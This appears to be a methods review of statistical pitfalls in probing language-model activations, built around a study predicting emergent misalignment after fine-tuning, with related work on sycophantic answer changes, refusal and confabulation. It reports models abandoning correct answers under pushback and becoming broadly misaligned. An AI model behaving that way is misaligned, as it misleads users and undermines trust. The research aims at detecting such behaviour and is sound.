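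*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which predicts whether a model's answers are correct, found that nested cross-validation made little difference. The AUROC was 0.905 with nesting and 0.910 without it for Qwen2-7B, and 0.788 and 0.761 for GPT-2-Large. The paper concludes that its choices did not inflate performance. However, the version without nesting always used eight dimensions instead of the best-scoring number for each model, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much searching for the best number would inflate the results. Both differences in AUROC are also smaller than the variation between folds, which was about 0.04 to 0.05.

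Searching for the best seed helps little, even when the search is nested. An analyst can instead fix one seed in advance or average the predictions from many seeds. The analyst can also run 20 or more seeds on the same folds and report the mean and standard deviation of R² to show how much the result depends on the seed.

Zhang and colleagues report how R² varies between subsets of questions. The standard deviation of their cross-validation scores was 0.04 to 0.06 for the 1,414 general questions and 0.08 to 0.11 for the 320 benchmark questions. The paper and slides don't report how R² varies between draws of the 150 directions. The researchers do report all twelve regressions, so the published range is not a selection of the best ones.

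### Near-duplicate prompts

Cross-validation also gives inflated results if held-out prompts have near-copies in the training data, a problem called leakage. A reworded question has almost the same activation as the original and usually a similar score, so a regression fitted to the original can do well on the rewording. If each prompt in a set of 320 has one near-copy among the 320 and the analyst assigns prompts to five folds at random, about 80% of the held-out prompts will have their copy among the 256 training prompts.

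The remedy is to hold out whole groups, so that all versions of a question fall in the same fold. For example, the 24 questions that Zhang and colleagues used to show how misalignment varies are eight questions, each in three formats: plain, with an instruction to answer in JSON, and with an instruction to answer in a code-like template. Training on two versions of the question about making money quickly and testing on the third would not show whether the regression works on a new question.

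Zhang and colleagues did not fit their lasso to those 24 questions. They created the 1,414 general questions by asking three language models for common user questions and then removing duplicates. Removing duplicates should prevent the worst leakage, but clusters of questions on the same topic may remain. Holding out whole topics would be a harder test, and more relevant to an analyst who wants to predict behaviour on unfamiliar subjects.

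Leakage can have little effect. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into a model's written reasoning and trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore, correct or follow them. They had up to 15 altered versions of each question, and reduced 10,752 activation coordinates to 128 principal components. For their main results, they held out whole questions. Splitting versions of the same question between the training and test sets changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

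Changing the labels affected the measured accuracy far more. The probe reached 99.9% accuracy with early labels that relied partly on keywords. With labels from a language-model judge, the same kind of probe on the same features reached 75.0%. Jia and Mu attribute the difference to keywords that reflected the type of inserted error instead of the model's behaviour. No split of the data would have revealed this flaw, because it affected both the training and test labels.

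### A signal that disappeared

Aamir and Bin Adil combined several of these safeguards in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (September 2026). They asked two small models trivia questions, then challenged their answers with one of four scripted replies, such as "Are you sure?". Qwen2.5-1.5B replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 41.8% of the time, and Llama-3.2-1B 43.1%. They tested whether activations recorded just before the second answer could predict whether the model would change its answer.

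One study built its probe from unprojected activations, taking the difference between the average activation before the model gave in and the average before it held firm, within each question. In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the in-sample AUROC for Qwen was 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. It was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer, which is suspicious because a real signal would probably be stronger at some layers than others. With whole questions held out, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Even the in-sample result shrank with more data: at the layer they selected, AUROC was 0.79 with 52 conversations but only 0.62 with 355.

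The full analysis had four parts:

- Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions, because conversations about the same question begin with the same text.
- They shuffled the outcomes within each question 20 times and repeated the analysis, to see what it finds when there is no signal.
- As a positive control, they used the same analysis to detect something that was certain to be in the activations, namely whether the user had challenged the answer at all.
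- They decided in advance that the probe would pass only if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and also more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Whole questions held out, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Shuffled average plus two standard deviations | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

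Both models failed. Qwen's result of 0.582 was slightly above the shuffled threshold, but it was the best of 28 layers. If the layers were independent and had no signal, the best of 28 would average about 0.57, given the shuffled mean of 0.504 and standard deviation of 0.035. The layers are correlated, so the expected best is lower than that, but 0.582 is still weak evidence of a signal.

The positive control rules out a broken analysis, but it doesn't show that the method could detect a weak signal, because the presence of a challenge is obvious from the prompt. Aamir and Bin Adil estimate that an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have comfortably exceeded the shuffled thresholds. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a faint signal, a nonlinear one, or one elsewhere in the network.

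Aamir and Bin Adil had planned to test whether removing the direction changes the models' behaviour, but only if the probe passed the preset bar of 0.70. It did not, so they did not run that experiment.

### Fitting 8,192 coordinates to 100 prompts

An analyst can also control overfitting without reducing the number of coordinates. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave 100 requests involving a mild conflict of values to Llama-3.3-70B. The model answered 58 of them substantively and asked for clarification or otherwise failed to engage on the other 42. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe on all 8,192 coordinates of the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would answer substantively.

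With 80 training prompts per fold, an unpenalised probe could fit the training data perfectly even if there was no signal. Projecting onto 150 random directions would not have changed that, since 150 is also more than 80. Jalal-Kamali instead used logistic regression with a ridge penalty, chose the penalty by nested cross-validation, and repeated the whole procedure on shuffled labels 200 times at each layer.

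Jalal-Kamali measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes, so chance is 0.5. It was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, with a peak of 0.866. From layer 16 onwards, accuracy was higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffles. Choosing the best layer can't have inflated the result by much, because so many layers did about equally well. The small number of prompts adds more uncertainty, with a standard error of about 0.03.

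A probe on the activations of a much smaller model, which wrote none of the responses, reached 0.72. Much of what the main probe detects may therefore be a property of the prompts, such as their ambiguity.

Jalal-Kamali also tested whether the activations influence the behaviour, using the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer 40. Removing this direction throughout the network reduced the number of non-answers from 21 to 9 on 50 prompts that were not used to calculate it. Removing a random direction left 19. When Jalal-Kamali swapped the two halves of the data, there were 23 non-answers with nothing removed, 5 after removing the calculated direction and 23 after removing a random one. This is stronger evidence than accuracy alone that the direction affects the behaviour, though it concerns one behaviour in one model.

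### What a permutation test rejects

A permutation test shuffles the scores among the prompts, repeats the fit, and records how well it performs when any match between activations and scores is accidental. The test can reject the hypothesis that the scores are unrelated to the activations, so that every assignment of scores to prompts was equally likely.

The p-value is (b + 1)/(w + 1), where w is the number of shuffles and b is the number that did at least as well as the real data. The added 1 counts the real assignment, which is one of the possible assignments. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this p-value is exact under suitable conditions on how the analyst draws the shuffles. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) notes that many software tools leave out the added 1, which understates the p-value by about 1/w and can make it zero.

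Zhang and colleagues' twelve p-values are all 1/201 because none of the 200 shuffles did as well as the real assignment (b = 0, w = 200). If the scores were unrelated to the activations, the real assignment would have a 1 in 201 chance of doing best. If none of 2,000 shuffles had done as well, the p-value would have been about 0.0005. The p-values can't be used to compare the regressions, because each is the smallest value possible with 200 shuffles.

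The floor also matters when there are several tests. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For twelve tests and an overall threshold of 0.05, that requires a p-value below 0.0042, which 200 shuffles can't produce. The real R² values were so far above the shuffled ones that this limitation of the test is no reason to doubt the result.

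The shuffled fits also show that the lasso controlled its weights. On the 320 benchmark questions, 95% of the shuffled fits had an R² between about −0.034 and −0.012. On the 1,414 general questions, the range was about −0.009 to −0.003. These values are close to those from always predicting the training mean, which gives an R² just below zero because the training and held-out means differ slightly. With five folds, that R² is about −0.02 for 320 questions and −0.004 for 1,414. The paper doesn't state the number of folds, but the widths of its confidence intervals are consistent with five folds repeated ten times. Least squares on 150 useless features would have given about −1.4 and −0.15, respectively.

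A low p-value does not mean that a relationship is strong. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes label shuffling as a way to check whether a classifier has found real structure, and the scikit-learn documentation warns that even weak structure can produce a low p-value. For example, if predictions for 1,414 held-out questions correlated at 0.14 with the scores, they would account for only 2% of the variance. But the correlation would be more than five standard errors from zero, so 200 shuffles would almost certainly give the same p-value of 1/201.

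Leakage doesn't necessarily raise the p-value either. Suppose a dataset contains many rewordings of each question, and the regression succeeds only by matching each prompt to its near-copies. Shuffling individual scores breaks those matches, so the shuffled fits fail and the real one looks highly significant. The scores and activations are related, but the regression may still be useless for new questions. How the analyst shuffles the scores determines what the test can show. Aamir and Bin Adil shuffled within questions, so differences between questions in how often the model gives in could not by themselves produce a significant result.

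Model selection is also a problem if it happens outside the permutation test. *Permutation-test-score* (2017), a post on the scikit-learn mailing list, warns against picking the best of several models and then reporting its p-value without a correction. One solution is to repeat the selection in every shuffle. An analyst who chose the best of 20 seeds would fit all 20 to each set of shuffled scores, record the highest R² each time, and compare the highest R² on the real scores with those values.

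Zhang and colleagues' permutation tests are strong evidence that activations and scores are related. Because the tests use the same 150 directions for the real and shuffled scores, they can't show whether 150 was a good number or whether another draw of directions would give a similar R². Answering those questions would require fitting the real scores again with different numbers of directions and different seeds.

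## What the number of directions does and does not measure

Zhang and colleagues used 150 random directions in all twelve of their regressions. The number of random directions a regression needs depends on the activations' variances, the number of prompts and the noise in the scores, so their results don't imply that emergent misalignment is about 150-dimensional. They make no claim about its dimension, a term that can mean several things here.

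### What "dimension" can mean

Suppose some prompts differ only in the time of day and the time of year they mention, and a model represents each of these as a position on its own circle. The time-of-day circle has a radius of 2, and the time-of-year circle has a radius of 1. Each circle takes up two coordinates, so the activations vary along four of 5,120 directions. If all times are equally common, the variances along those four directions are 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

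The harmlessness score rises steadily with the time-of-day coordinate that is highest at noon and lowest at midnight. An analyst projects the activations onto 20 random directions and fits a lasso.

| Quantity | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of random directions (k) | How many directions the analyst chose to keep | 20 |
| Rank of the activations | How many perpendicular directions they vary along | 4 |
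| Effective rank of the activations | Total variance divided by the largest variance along one direction | 2.5 |
| Local dimension | How many independent ways there are to move between neighbouring activations | 2 |
| Smallest predictive subspace | The fewest directions that predict the score as well as the full activation does | 1 |
| Features kept by lasso | How many projections have a non-zero weight | 0 to 4 |

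The effective rank is the stable rank defined earlier. Another version, the participation ratio, divides the square of the total variance by the sum of the squared variances and gives 2.9. The local dimension is lower than the rank because the activations lie on a curved surface. A small movement along the surface can change only the time of day or the time of year, but the whole surface spans four dimensions.

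The number of features that lasso keeps depends on the penalty, and a large enough penalty removes them all. All 20 projections are mixtures of the same four coordinates, so four of them can reproduce any linear prediction. If the analyst doubled k to 40, every other entry in the table would stay the same.

When a linear probe predicts a single score, the smallest predictive subspace always has one dimension, because the prediction depends only on the activation's projection onto one direction, the probe's weight vector. This is true whether the analyst fitted the probe to 150 random projections or to all 5,120 coordinates.

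A weighted sum of squared projections can depend on as many directions as it has terms. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the 150 squares their lasso kept. That number would describe the fitted formula more than the model, because a new draw of directions would give a different formula. For two independent sets of 150 directions in 5,120 dimensions, a vector in the span of one set has, on average, only 2.9% of its squared length in the span of the other. Both sets can still predict equally well, so neither span is the only one that carries the signal.

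### The argument from 150 directions

Written out in full, the argument that misalignment is about 150-dimensional needs four premises:

1. Projections onto 150 random directions predict the behaviour.
2. Far fewer random directions would not predict it as well.
3. The number of random directions needed to predict a behaviour equals the number of directions it depends on.
4. This number is a property of the model's behaviour and would be the same with other prompts, more data or less noise.

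The evidence supports only the first, and only partly, because the cross-validated R² was 0.22 to 0.52. Zhang and colleagues tested only one value of k, the number of directions, so their results don't show whether 40 directions would have done as well or whether 500 would have done much better.

The third premise is false even in simple cases. Suppose a score depends on a single principal component with variance λ, and the analyst wants random projections that retain 90% of the signal. The retained share is λ/(λ + κ), so κ has to be λ/9. The number of directions is then the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) over all components. For the earlier example of 20 components with variance 100 and 5,100 with variance 1, a signal in a large component requires κ = 11.1, which gives

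k = 20 × 0.9 + 5,100 × 1/12.1 ≈ 439

The answer changes completely with the variances of the other components:

| How the activations vary | Random directions needed for 90% of the signal |
|---|---|
| Only along the component that carries the signal | 1 |
| 20 large components and 5,100 small ones, signal in a large one | 439 |
| Equally along all 5,120 components | 4,608 |

In every row, the score depends on one direction, and only the noise from the other components differs. Twenty behaviours, each depending on a different large component, would also need 439 directions to keep 90% of each signal. We therefore can't tell from the number of random directions whether the dependence is one-dimensional or twenty-dimensional.

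A behaviour can also seem to have no linear signal even when the activations determine its score completely. Suppose the score is an exact linear function of the activations, spread evenly over the 5,100 small components, where 150 random directions retain only 2.7% of a signal. Least squares on 1,131 training prompts would then have an expected R² of about −0.12, and R² would also be negative for any other number of directions below 1,131.

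### Why the best number of directions moves

The fourth premise fails because the best k depends on the amount of data. In the earlier example, the best k rose from about 45 with 256 training prompts to about 200 with 1,131, although the model and the behaviour stayed the same. With unlimited prompts, adding directions never makes least squares worse, so the best k would be the full width of 5,120.

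Noise in the scores has a similar effect. Suppose a linear probe could explain 95% of the variance in the scores when the analyst averages 50 sampled answers per prompt, and the other 5% is sampling noise. Averaging fewer answers increases the noise. For 1,131 training prompts and a signal in the large components, the formula for the test error gives:

| Answers per prompt | Linearly predictable share | Best number of directions | R² at that number |
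|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | about 450 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 60% | about 200 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 28% | about 90 | 0.10 |

The value of k at which R² stops improving can reflect the quality of the measurements. An analyst who treated this value as the "dimension" would get 450 with 50 answers per prompt and 90 with one. When the scores are noisier, the error added by estimating another weight exceeds the signal added by another direction at a smaller k.

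### What success with few directions does show

Because BERT, an image transformer and ResNet-50 lost little accuracy under random projection, Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov conclude that the networks' solutions are low-dimensional. They call a subspace an effective solution subspace if it is much smaller than the full feature space and its best linear classifier comes within a tolerance ε of the best classifier on all the features.

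Under this definition, a successful random projection is direct evidence that such a subspace exists and that the smallest one has at most k dimensions. A single draw is enough to show this, but showing that most random subspaces of that size work would take more draws. The bound depends on the kind of data, the use of a linear classifier and the tolerance.

For ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, the number of random directions needed depends heavily on how much accuracy the classifier may lose. If it may lose 2.5 percentage points, 128 directions are enough, but if it may lose only one point, even 1,024 are slightly too few.

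The number of classes gives another upper bound. A linear classifier with C classes decides using only the differences between C scores, so its decision depends on at most C − 1 directions. BERT's task has three classes, so two directions are enough without any loss, and a bound of 64 adds nothing. ResNet-50's task has 100 classes, so 99 directions are enough, which is fewer than the 128 that Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov tested. Only the image transformer, which also has 100 classes, gives a tighter bound, because it lost less than one point with 64 random directions.

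Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov also argue that the features must lie on a nearly flat surface, because random projection would mix up the classes if the surface were highly curved or tangled. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this, because a classifier can succeed with a projection that discards most of the features' geometry but keeps the differences between classes.

Success with random directions limits where the signal can be. If k directions keep a share s of the signal from some component, at most k/s components can have as much variance as that one, because each of them would contribute at least s to the sum that defines κ, and that sum equals k. An R² of 0.52 from 150 raw projections would mean that at least part of the signal lies along one of the 288 components with the most variance. This would be a useful finding about misalignment, but it concerns the signal's position in the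 spectrum, not its dimension. The limit also applies only approximately to Zhang and colleagues' squared projections.

*Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* explicitly draws no such conclusion from its 64 random projections, and it also checks whether their number affects its results. The study ranks a model's layers by how easily a diffusion model could reproduce their activations, using statistics computed from the projections. It repeats the ranking with 128, 256 and 512 projections and with all 4,096 coordinates, and each new ranking has a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the original. Some of the underlying statistics changed with the number of projections, but the study needed only the order of the layers, which barely changed.

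The effective rank of the projected activations can't exceed 64, whichever model they come from. According to the study, a value near one doesn't mean the activations are one-dimensional. If one component has a variance of 1,000,000 and 5,119 others each have a variance of 1, the effective rank is about 1.005 but the rank is 5,120. Any of the smaller components could still carry the signal for a behaviour.

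### Choosing directions with the outcomes

Choosing directions for their ability to predict gives a better estimate of how many matter. Paris and Finn (2026) did this for brain recordings in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*. They used language-model activations to predict people's brain responses to a podcast, a film and spoken stories. The podcast and film responses were recorded with electrodes inside the skull, and the story responses with fMRI.

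Paris and Finn used reduced-rank regression, which predicts many outcomes from a few shared directions. If the responses at three recording sites are 2, −1 and 5 times the same weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, one direction is enough to predict all three. If one of them depends on a different weighted sum, a second direction is needed. Paris and Finn first fitted a ridge regression to all the recording sites, then found the k activation directions that produce the main patterns in its predictions. They fitted a new ridge regression on those k directions and tested it on held-out data. For comparison, they also fitted and tested a ridge regression on the top k principal components of the activations.

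Paris and Finn defined the saturation rank as the smallest k at which performance reached 99% of its peak, for both weakly and strongly predictable sites. Reduced-rank regression saturated at tens of dimensions in all three datasets, with a mean of 20 for the podcast dataset. Principal components generally needed hundreds of dimensions to perform comparably, so an analyst who tried only principal components would have overestimated the number of useful directions at least tenfold. They did not test random directions.

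The directions also transferred between people. Paris and Finn found directions using all participants but one, then fitted only the final regression to the remaining person's data. Tens of dimensions again gave nearly the best performance, so the low rank is not just a result of fitting each person's noise.

The exact number is less certain. Paris and Finn left out groups of sites whose peak correlation was 0.005 or less. When they lowered this cutoff to zero, the saturation rank for some model layers rose by about 1,000. Reduced-rank regression needed fewer dimensions than principal components at every recovery threshold they tried. This comparison is therefore more reliable than the value of 20.

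They also leave open whether the low rank comes from the language models or from the recordings, which may be too coarse to reveal more dimensions. The low rank also held for a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, so language training can't be the whole explanation. This points towards the recordings or the stimuli.

The number of labelled concepts can also limit the dimension in advance. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, looked for activation directions that represent a reasoning concept in the same way in prose, code and mathematical notation. They averaged the activations for each of 18 concepts and kept the top ten principal components of those averages. Eighteen points span at most 17 dimensions, so this method could not have found a 50-dimensional subspace.

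In one test, Yuan and Su replaced part of an activation with the corresponding part from the same concept in another form. Replacing the part along their ten directions preserved 90–96% of the model's top predicted tokens, compared with 60–74% for the ten directions of greatest variance. The labels clearly led to a different choice of directions. But the high percentage is weak evidence that those ten directions carry the reasoning, because replacing ten random directions out of thousands would also change very little.

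Work on emergent misalignment often uses a single direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), for example, estimates one for each fine-tuned model by contrasting its aligned and misaligned responses. A contrast between two groups gives one direction however many the model uses, so this doesn't show that misalignment is one-dimensional. Researchers have also studied the same behaviour through 150 random directions, so the number of directions depends heavily on the method.

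*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares an estimated subspace with a random one of the same rank. Removing the estimated subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. Removing the random one left the misalignment rate at 27.5%, almost the same as with no removal. The paper notes that the two subspaces may carry different shares of the residual stream, so the difference in results may not come only from which directions were removed. Still, the number of directions in a subspace doesn't determine the effect of removing it. Removing a few random directions should have little effect, because almost all of any signal remains in the thousands of others.

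### Intrinsic dimension in the space of weights

An established measure called intrinsic dimension counts random directions in the space of a network's weights rather than its activations. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor et al., 2018) introduces it with a problem that has 1,000 weights. The first 100 must sum to 1, the next 100 to 2, and so on until the last 100, which must sum to 10. The solutions to these ten conditions form a 990-dimensional plane. A random subspace with at least ten dimensions almost certainly meets that plane and a smaller one almost certainly misses it, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

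To measure this for a real network, Li and colleagues freeze the initial weights θ₀ and a random matrix P, and train only a short list of numbers z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

They lengthen z until the network performs 90% as well as it does with ordinary training. For a network with 199,210 weights that recognises handwritten digits, z had to contain about 750 numbers. Across 20 such networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the required length of z varied by a factor of only 1.33.

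Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 90% of full performance because requiring full performance gave unstable results. Under that stricter requirement, the number of directions could be nearly as high as the number of weights, or much lower if the restriction happened to improve accuracy slightly.

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the method to language models. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 207 trained numbers to reach 90% of full performance at recognising paraphrases. Without a separate scaling factor for each layer, it needed 322. They call the estimate crude and think the true value is probably much lower, because random directions give only an upper bound. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), training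 in a random ten-dimensional subspace reached the same final loss as training all the weights, though more slowly.

These numbers are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 150, which is the number of measurements the analyst kept from each activation. The 207 is the number of independent adjustments to the weights needed to learn a task, and a network trained in a random 207-dimensional subspace of its weights still computes and uses its full activations.

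The two procedures coincide for a linear probe whose weights start at zero, because its prediction for an activation a is a·(Pz), which equals (Pᵀa)·z, a regression on random projections. Even then, the number of random projections needed doesn't measure how many directions the behaviour depends on. Suppose the scores are an exact linear function of the activations, so that they depend on one direction, and the activations vary in every direction. Only one weight vector is exactly right, and reaching it takes all 5,120 dimensions. In the example with a signal in one large component, the scores also depend on one direction, but reaching 90% of the full R² takes 439 dimensions.

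### Measurements that would support a claim about dimension

An analyst who wanted to estimate the dimension of a behaviour would need several measurements together:

- A sweep over k, from a few directions to the full width, with 20 or more random seeds at each value, shows where performance levels off and how much that depends on the draw.
- Repeating the sweep with a quarter, half and all of the prompts, and with fewer sampled answers per prompt, shows whether the plateau moves. If it keeps rising with more data, it is not the dimension of the behaviour.
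- The activation spectrum, estimated from unscored prompts, gives the number of random directions that a signal in any given component would need. If the sweep matches the curve for a signal in one component, there is no reason to infer a higher dimension.
- A supervised low-rank fit, such as reduced-rank regression, estimates the number of useful directions more directly. Its rank should also stay the same with more prompts and less noise.

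Ten values of k, 20 seeds and three sample sizes make 600 cross-validated fits, which is practical for regressions this small. The low-rank fit is harder to arrange because it needs several scores for each prompt. With only one score, a linear fit always has rank one.

Zhang and colleagues may already have enough data for a small version. Their appendix lists four fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct tested on the 320 benchmark questions. Two were trained on insecure code at different learning rates, one on financial advice and one on medical advice. A reduced-rank regression on all four scores would have a rank between one and four. A rank of one would mean that the same weighted sum of the original model's activations predicts misalignment after all four runs, apart from a change of scale. With linear fits, finding 150 dimensions would require scores from at least 150 such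 runs or behaviours.

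## What a successful prediction shows about the model

It is tempting to conclude from Zhang and colleagues' regressions that the original model already represented a tendency to misbehave on certain questions, and that fine-tuning brought it out. That conclusion combines three claims, each needing different evidence:

- The activations predict the behaviour. A good score on held-out prompts, well above the scores for shuffled outcomes, is enough to show this.
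- The model represents something specific to the behaviour. For this, the activations have to predict better than simpler properties of the prompt, such as its topic, length and format.
- That representation causes the behaviour. For this, an experiment has to change the representation while the model runs, and the behaviour has to change more than it does after a comparable change elsewhere in the activations.

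Zhang and colleagues show that the activations predict the scores. Beyond that, they suggest only that some properties of the prompts, as the original model processes them, may be related to the scores after fine-tuning.

### Topic, length and format

The rival explanation is that the lasso's predictions depend only on the type of question. Suppose a fifth of the 1,414 general questions are about money, and a model trained on risky financial advice scores 44 points lower on those than on the rest. The scores in that setup have a standard deviation of about 26.5, so a predictor that used only whether a question was about money would have an R² of 0.44, equal to the lasso's best result on the general questions.

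The format of a request can also change a model's harmlessness score by more than 20 points. After training on insecure code, one of Zhang and colleagues' models averaged 79.8 for harmlessness on a plain question about making money quickly. The average was 96.6 when the prompt asked for an answer in JSON and 73.7 when it included a code-like template. The lasso used other questions, so format may not explain its predictions.

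The paper's closest equivalent to a competing predictor is the pretrained model's own harmlessness score for each question. This score's correlation with the fine-tuned models' scores averaged 0.30 on both large question sets, which accounts for 9% of the variance. The activations predicted more of the variance, but a label for each question's topic might also do so.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare the lasso with a regression on the prompt's text. Such a baseline often uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in each prompt and gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts. An analyst could add the prompt's length, format and topic, and fit the regression on the same folds as the lasso.

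If a text-only regression came close to the lasso's highest R² of 0.52, the lasso's result would not be evidence of anything specific to misalignment. If it reached only 0.2, the rival explanation would be incomplete, since the gap would be much larger than the variation between folds. A stricter test would compare questions on the same topic with similar length and format. If the rival explanation is correct, the lasso should not be able to rank these questions.

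The model computes its activations from the prompt alone, so they can't contain information that the text lacks. A text-only baseline tests whether the model has put that information into a form that a simple regression can use. Word counts are a weak baseline, and the activations of a smaller model, which Jalal-Kamali used, are a stronger one.

### Probes compared with text-only baselines

The text alone is sometimes enough to make a successful prediction. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes on six open-weight model families, before and after post-training, to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The baselines were classifiers on short sequences of characters, on words and word pairs, and on 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. Another baseline was a probe on the average input embedding, the mean of the tokens' vectors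 before the first layer.

Laubrock measured performance as d′, which is 0 at chance and increases as the two classes separate. The table also gives the equivalent AUROC.

| Texts | Probe on activations (median) | Words and word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | d′ 1.35, AUROC 0.83 | d′ 1.73, AUROC 0.89 |
| Newspaper segments | d′ 2.66, AUROC 0.97 | AUROC at least 0.99 |
| Textbook summaries | d′ 3.70, AUROC 0.996 | AUROC at least 0.99 |

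Word counts did as well as the probes or better. On the chat messages, the input embeddings reached a d′ of 1.48, and the network's layers added nothing that helped the probe. The models represent authorship in the sense that a probe can decode it, but the probe's success is not evidence of special processing.

Results for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were similar in one of two models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes with TF-IDF on the text of the responses. The probes' AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher for a Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 higher for a Llama model.

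Activations help more when the meaning depends on how words combine, because word counts have trouble with phrases like "not bad". In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), an activation-based method reached an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment, against 0.83 for TF-IDF. Activations can also help more once a model has started working on a problem. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes beat TF-IDF modestly before the model reasoned about whether to intervene, and substantially afterwards. Zhang and colleagues take their activations from the prompt, before the model answers.

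Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, judges a probe only by its margin over the strongest of four text-based baselines. The baselines use word counts, features such as length and year, and labels for the question's domain and expected difficulty. For factual questions that the model does not answer correctly, the probe uses the activation just before the answer starts to predict whether the model will refuse or confidently give a wrong answer. Its margin was 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin of 2.2 points was within the variation between folds.

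The probe beat the baseline by only 2.4 points when predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, which is also within the noise. Kazei notes that small margins are biased upwards, because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of four. The same activations can therefore contain a behaviour-specific signal for refusal and almost none for correctness.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

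An older concern is that a probe may learn a task from its training labels instead of detecting something the network has already computed. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to test for this. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang called a probe selective if it did much better on the real task than on the control task.

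In a control task, memorising can help on new examples because the words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, with the same labels. A permutation test shuffles the scores individually, so memorising one prompt's score doesn't help predict another's.

To design a similar control for misalignment, an analyst could calculate each topic's average score and each question's deviation from that average, then shuffle the averages among topics and the deviations within each topic. Only the topic would then predict the new scores. If the lasso predicted them as well as it predicted the real ones, its original R² would not be evidence of anything beyond topic.

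In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) use simpler controls for probes that detect concepts such as ambition and envy. They randomise either the labels or the input tokens in the training data, then test the probe on the original test data. A sharp drop in accuracy shows that the probe needs a real relationship between activations and labels, but that relationship could still come from wording. To address this, they generate the dataset's examples with and without the concept from the same sentence template.

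Another long-standing baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about language, yet its activations still depend on the prompt's words. At the input, each token v has a random vector e(v). If f(v) is the fraction of the prompt's tokens that are v, the average vector is

Σ f(v) e(v)

with the sum running over the vocabulary. This is a random projection of the prompt's token frequencies, so a probe on an untrained network can do well for the same reason that word counts do. Later layers mix in some information about word order.

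Paris and Finn recently used this baseline in their comparison with an untrained GPT-2. To apply it to misalignment, an analyst could run the same questions through a randomly initialised copy of Qwen. If its activations gave a similar R², the lasso would not need anything Qwen had learned in training.

### From representation to cause

Even a clear representation may have no effect on the behaviour it predicts. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested this with the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a paper loss, which they could still win back, than after a realized loss, which is settled. Walsh and Barkett wrote matched pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was open or settled. From 756 pairs, they calculated the direction between the average activations of the two versions at layer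 18 of Gemma 3 4B. In 91% of another 756 pairs, the settled version had the higher projection onto this direction.

The projection also seemed to predict how much the model would bet, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs (CHF). Across prompts, an increase of one standard deviation predicted an 84.44 CHF larger wager. With controls for the prompt's domain, amounts, source and similar properties, the figure fell to 5.21 CHF (p = 0.776). Within matched pairs, the difference in projection correlated only weakly with the difference in wager (correlation 0.072, about 0.5% of the variance). Walsh and Barkett conclude that the original association came from the structure of the prompts.

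They then steered the model along the direction. If the direction controlled risk-taking, positive and negative pushes should have had opposite effects. Instead, the average wager rose by 7 to 15 CHF with positive pushes and by 12 CHF with a negative one, and the median change was zero every time. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one way of steering, so a different intervention might still control risk-taking.

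A model can also represent something and answer as if it did not. Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B, a probe separated true from false statements perfectly, but the model was more likely to answer "true" to false statements than to true ones (d′ of −0.88). After supervised fine-tuning, its answers were also perfect. A probe on the base model would therefore have predicted whether a statement was true, but it would have predicted the model's answers poorly.

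Kazei found a narrow causal effect. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B's activations along a refusal direction made the first word of every answer the start of a refusal, but only about a third of the answers went on to be actual refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations produced refusals at the same rate. The direction therefore controls how the answer begins, and the rest seems to follow from those words. Three methods of finding the direction gave vectors 50° to 81° apart, and all three vectors had this effect, so a successful intervention doesn't identify a unique direction.

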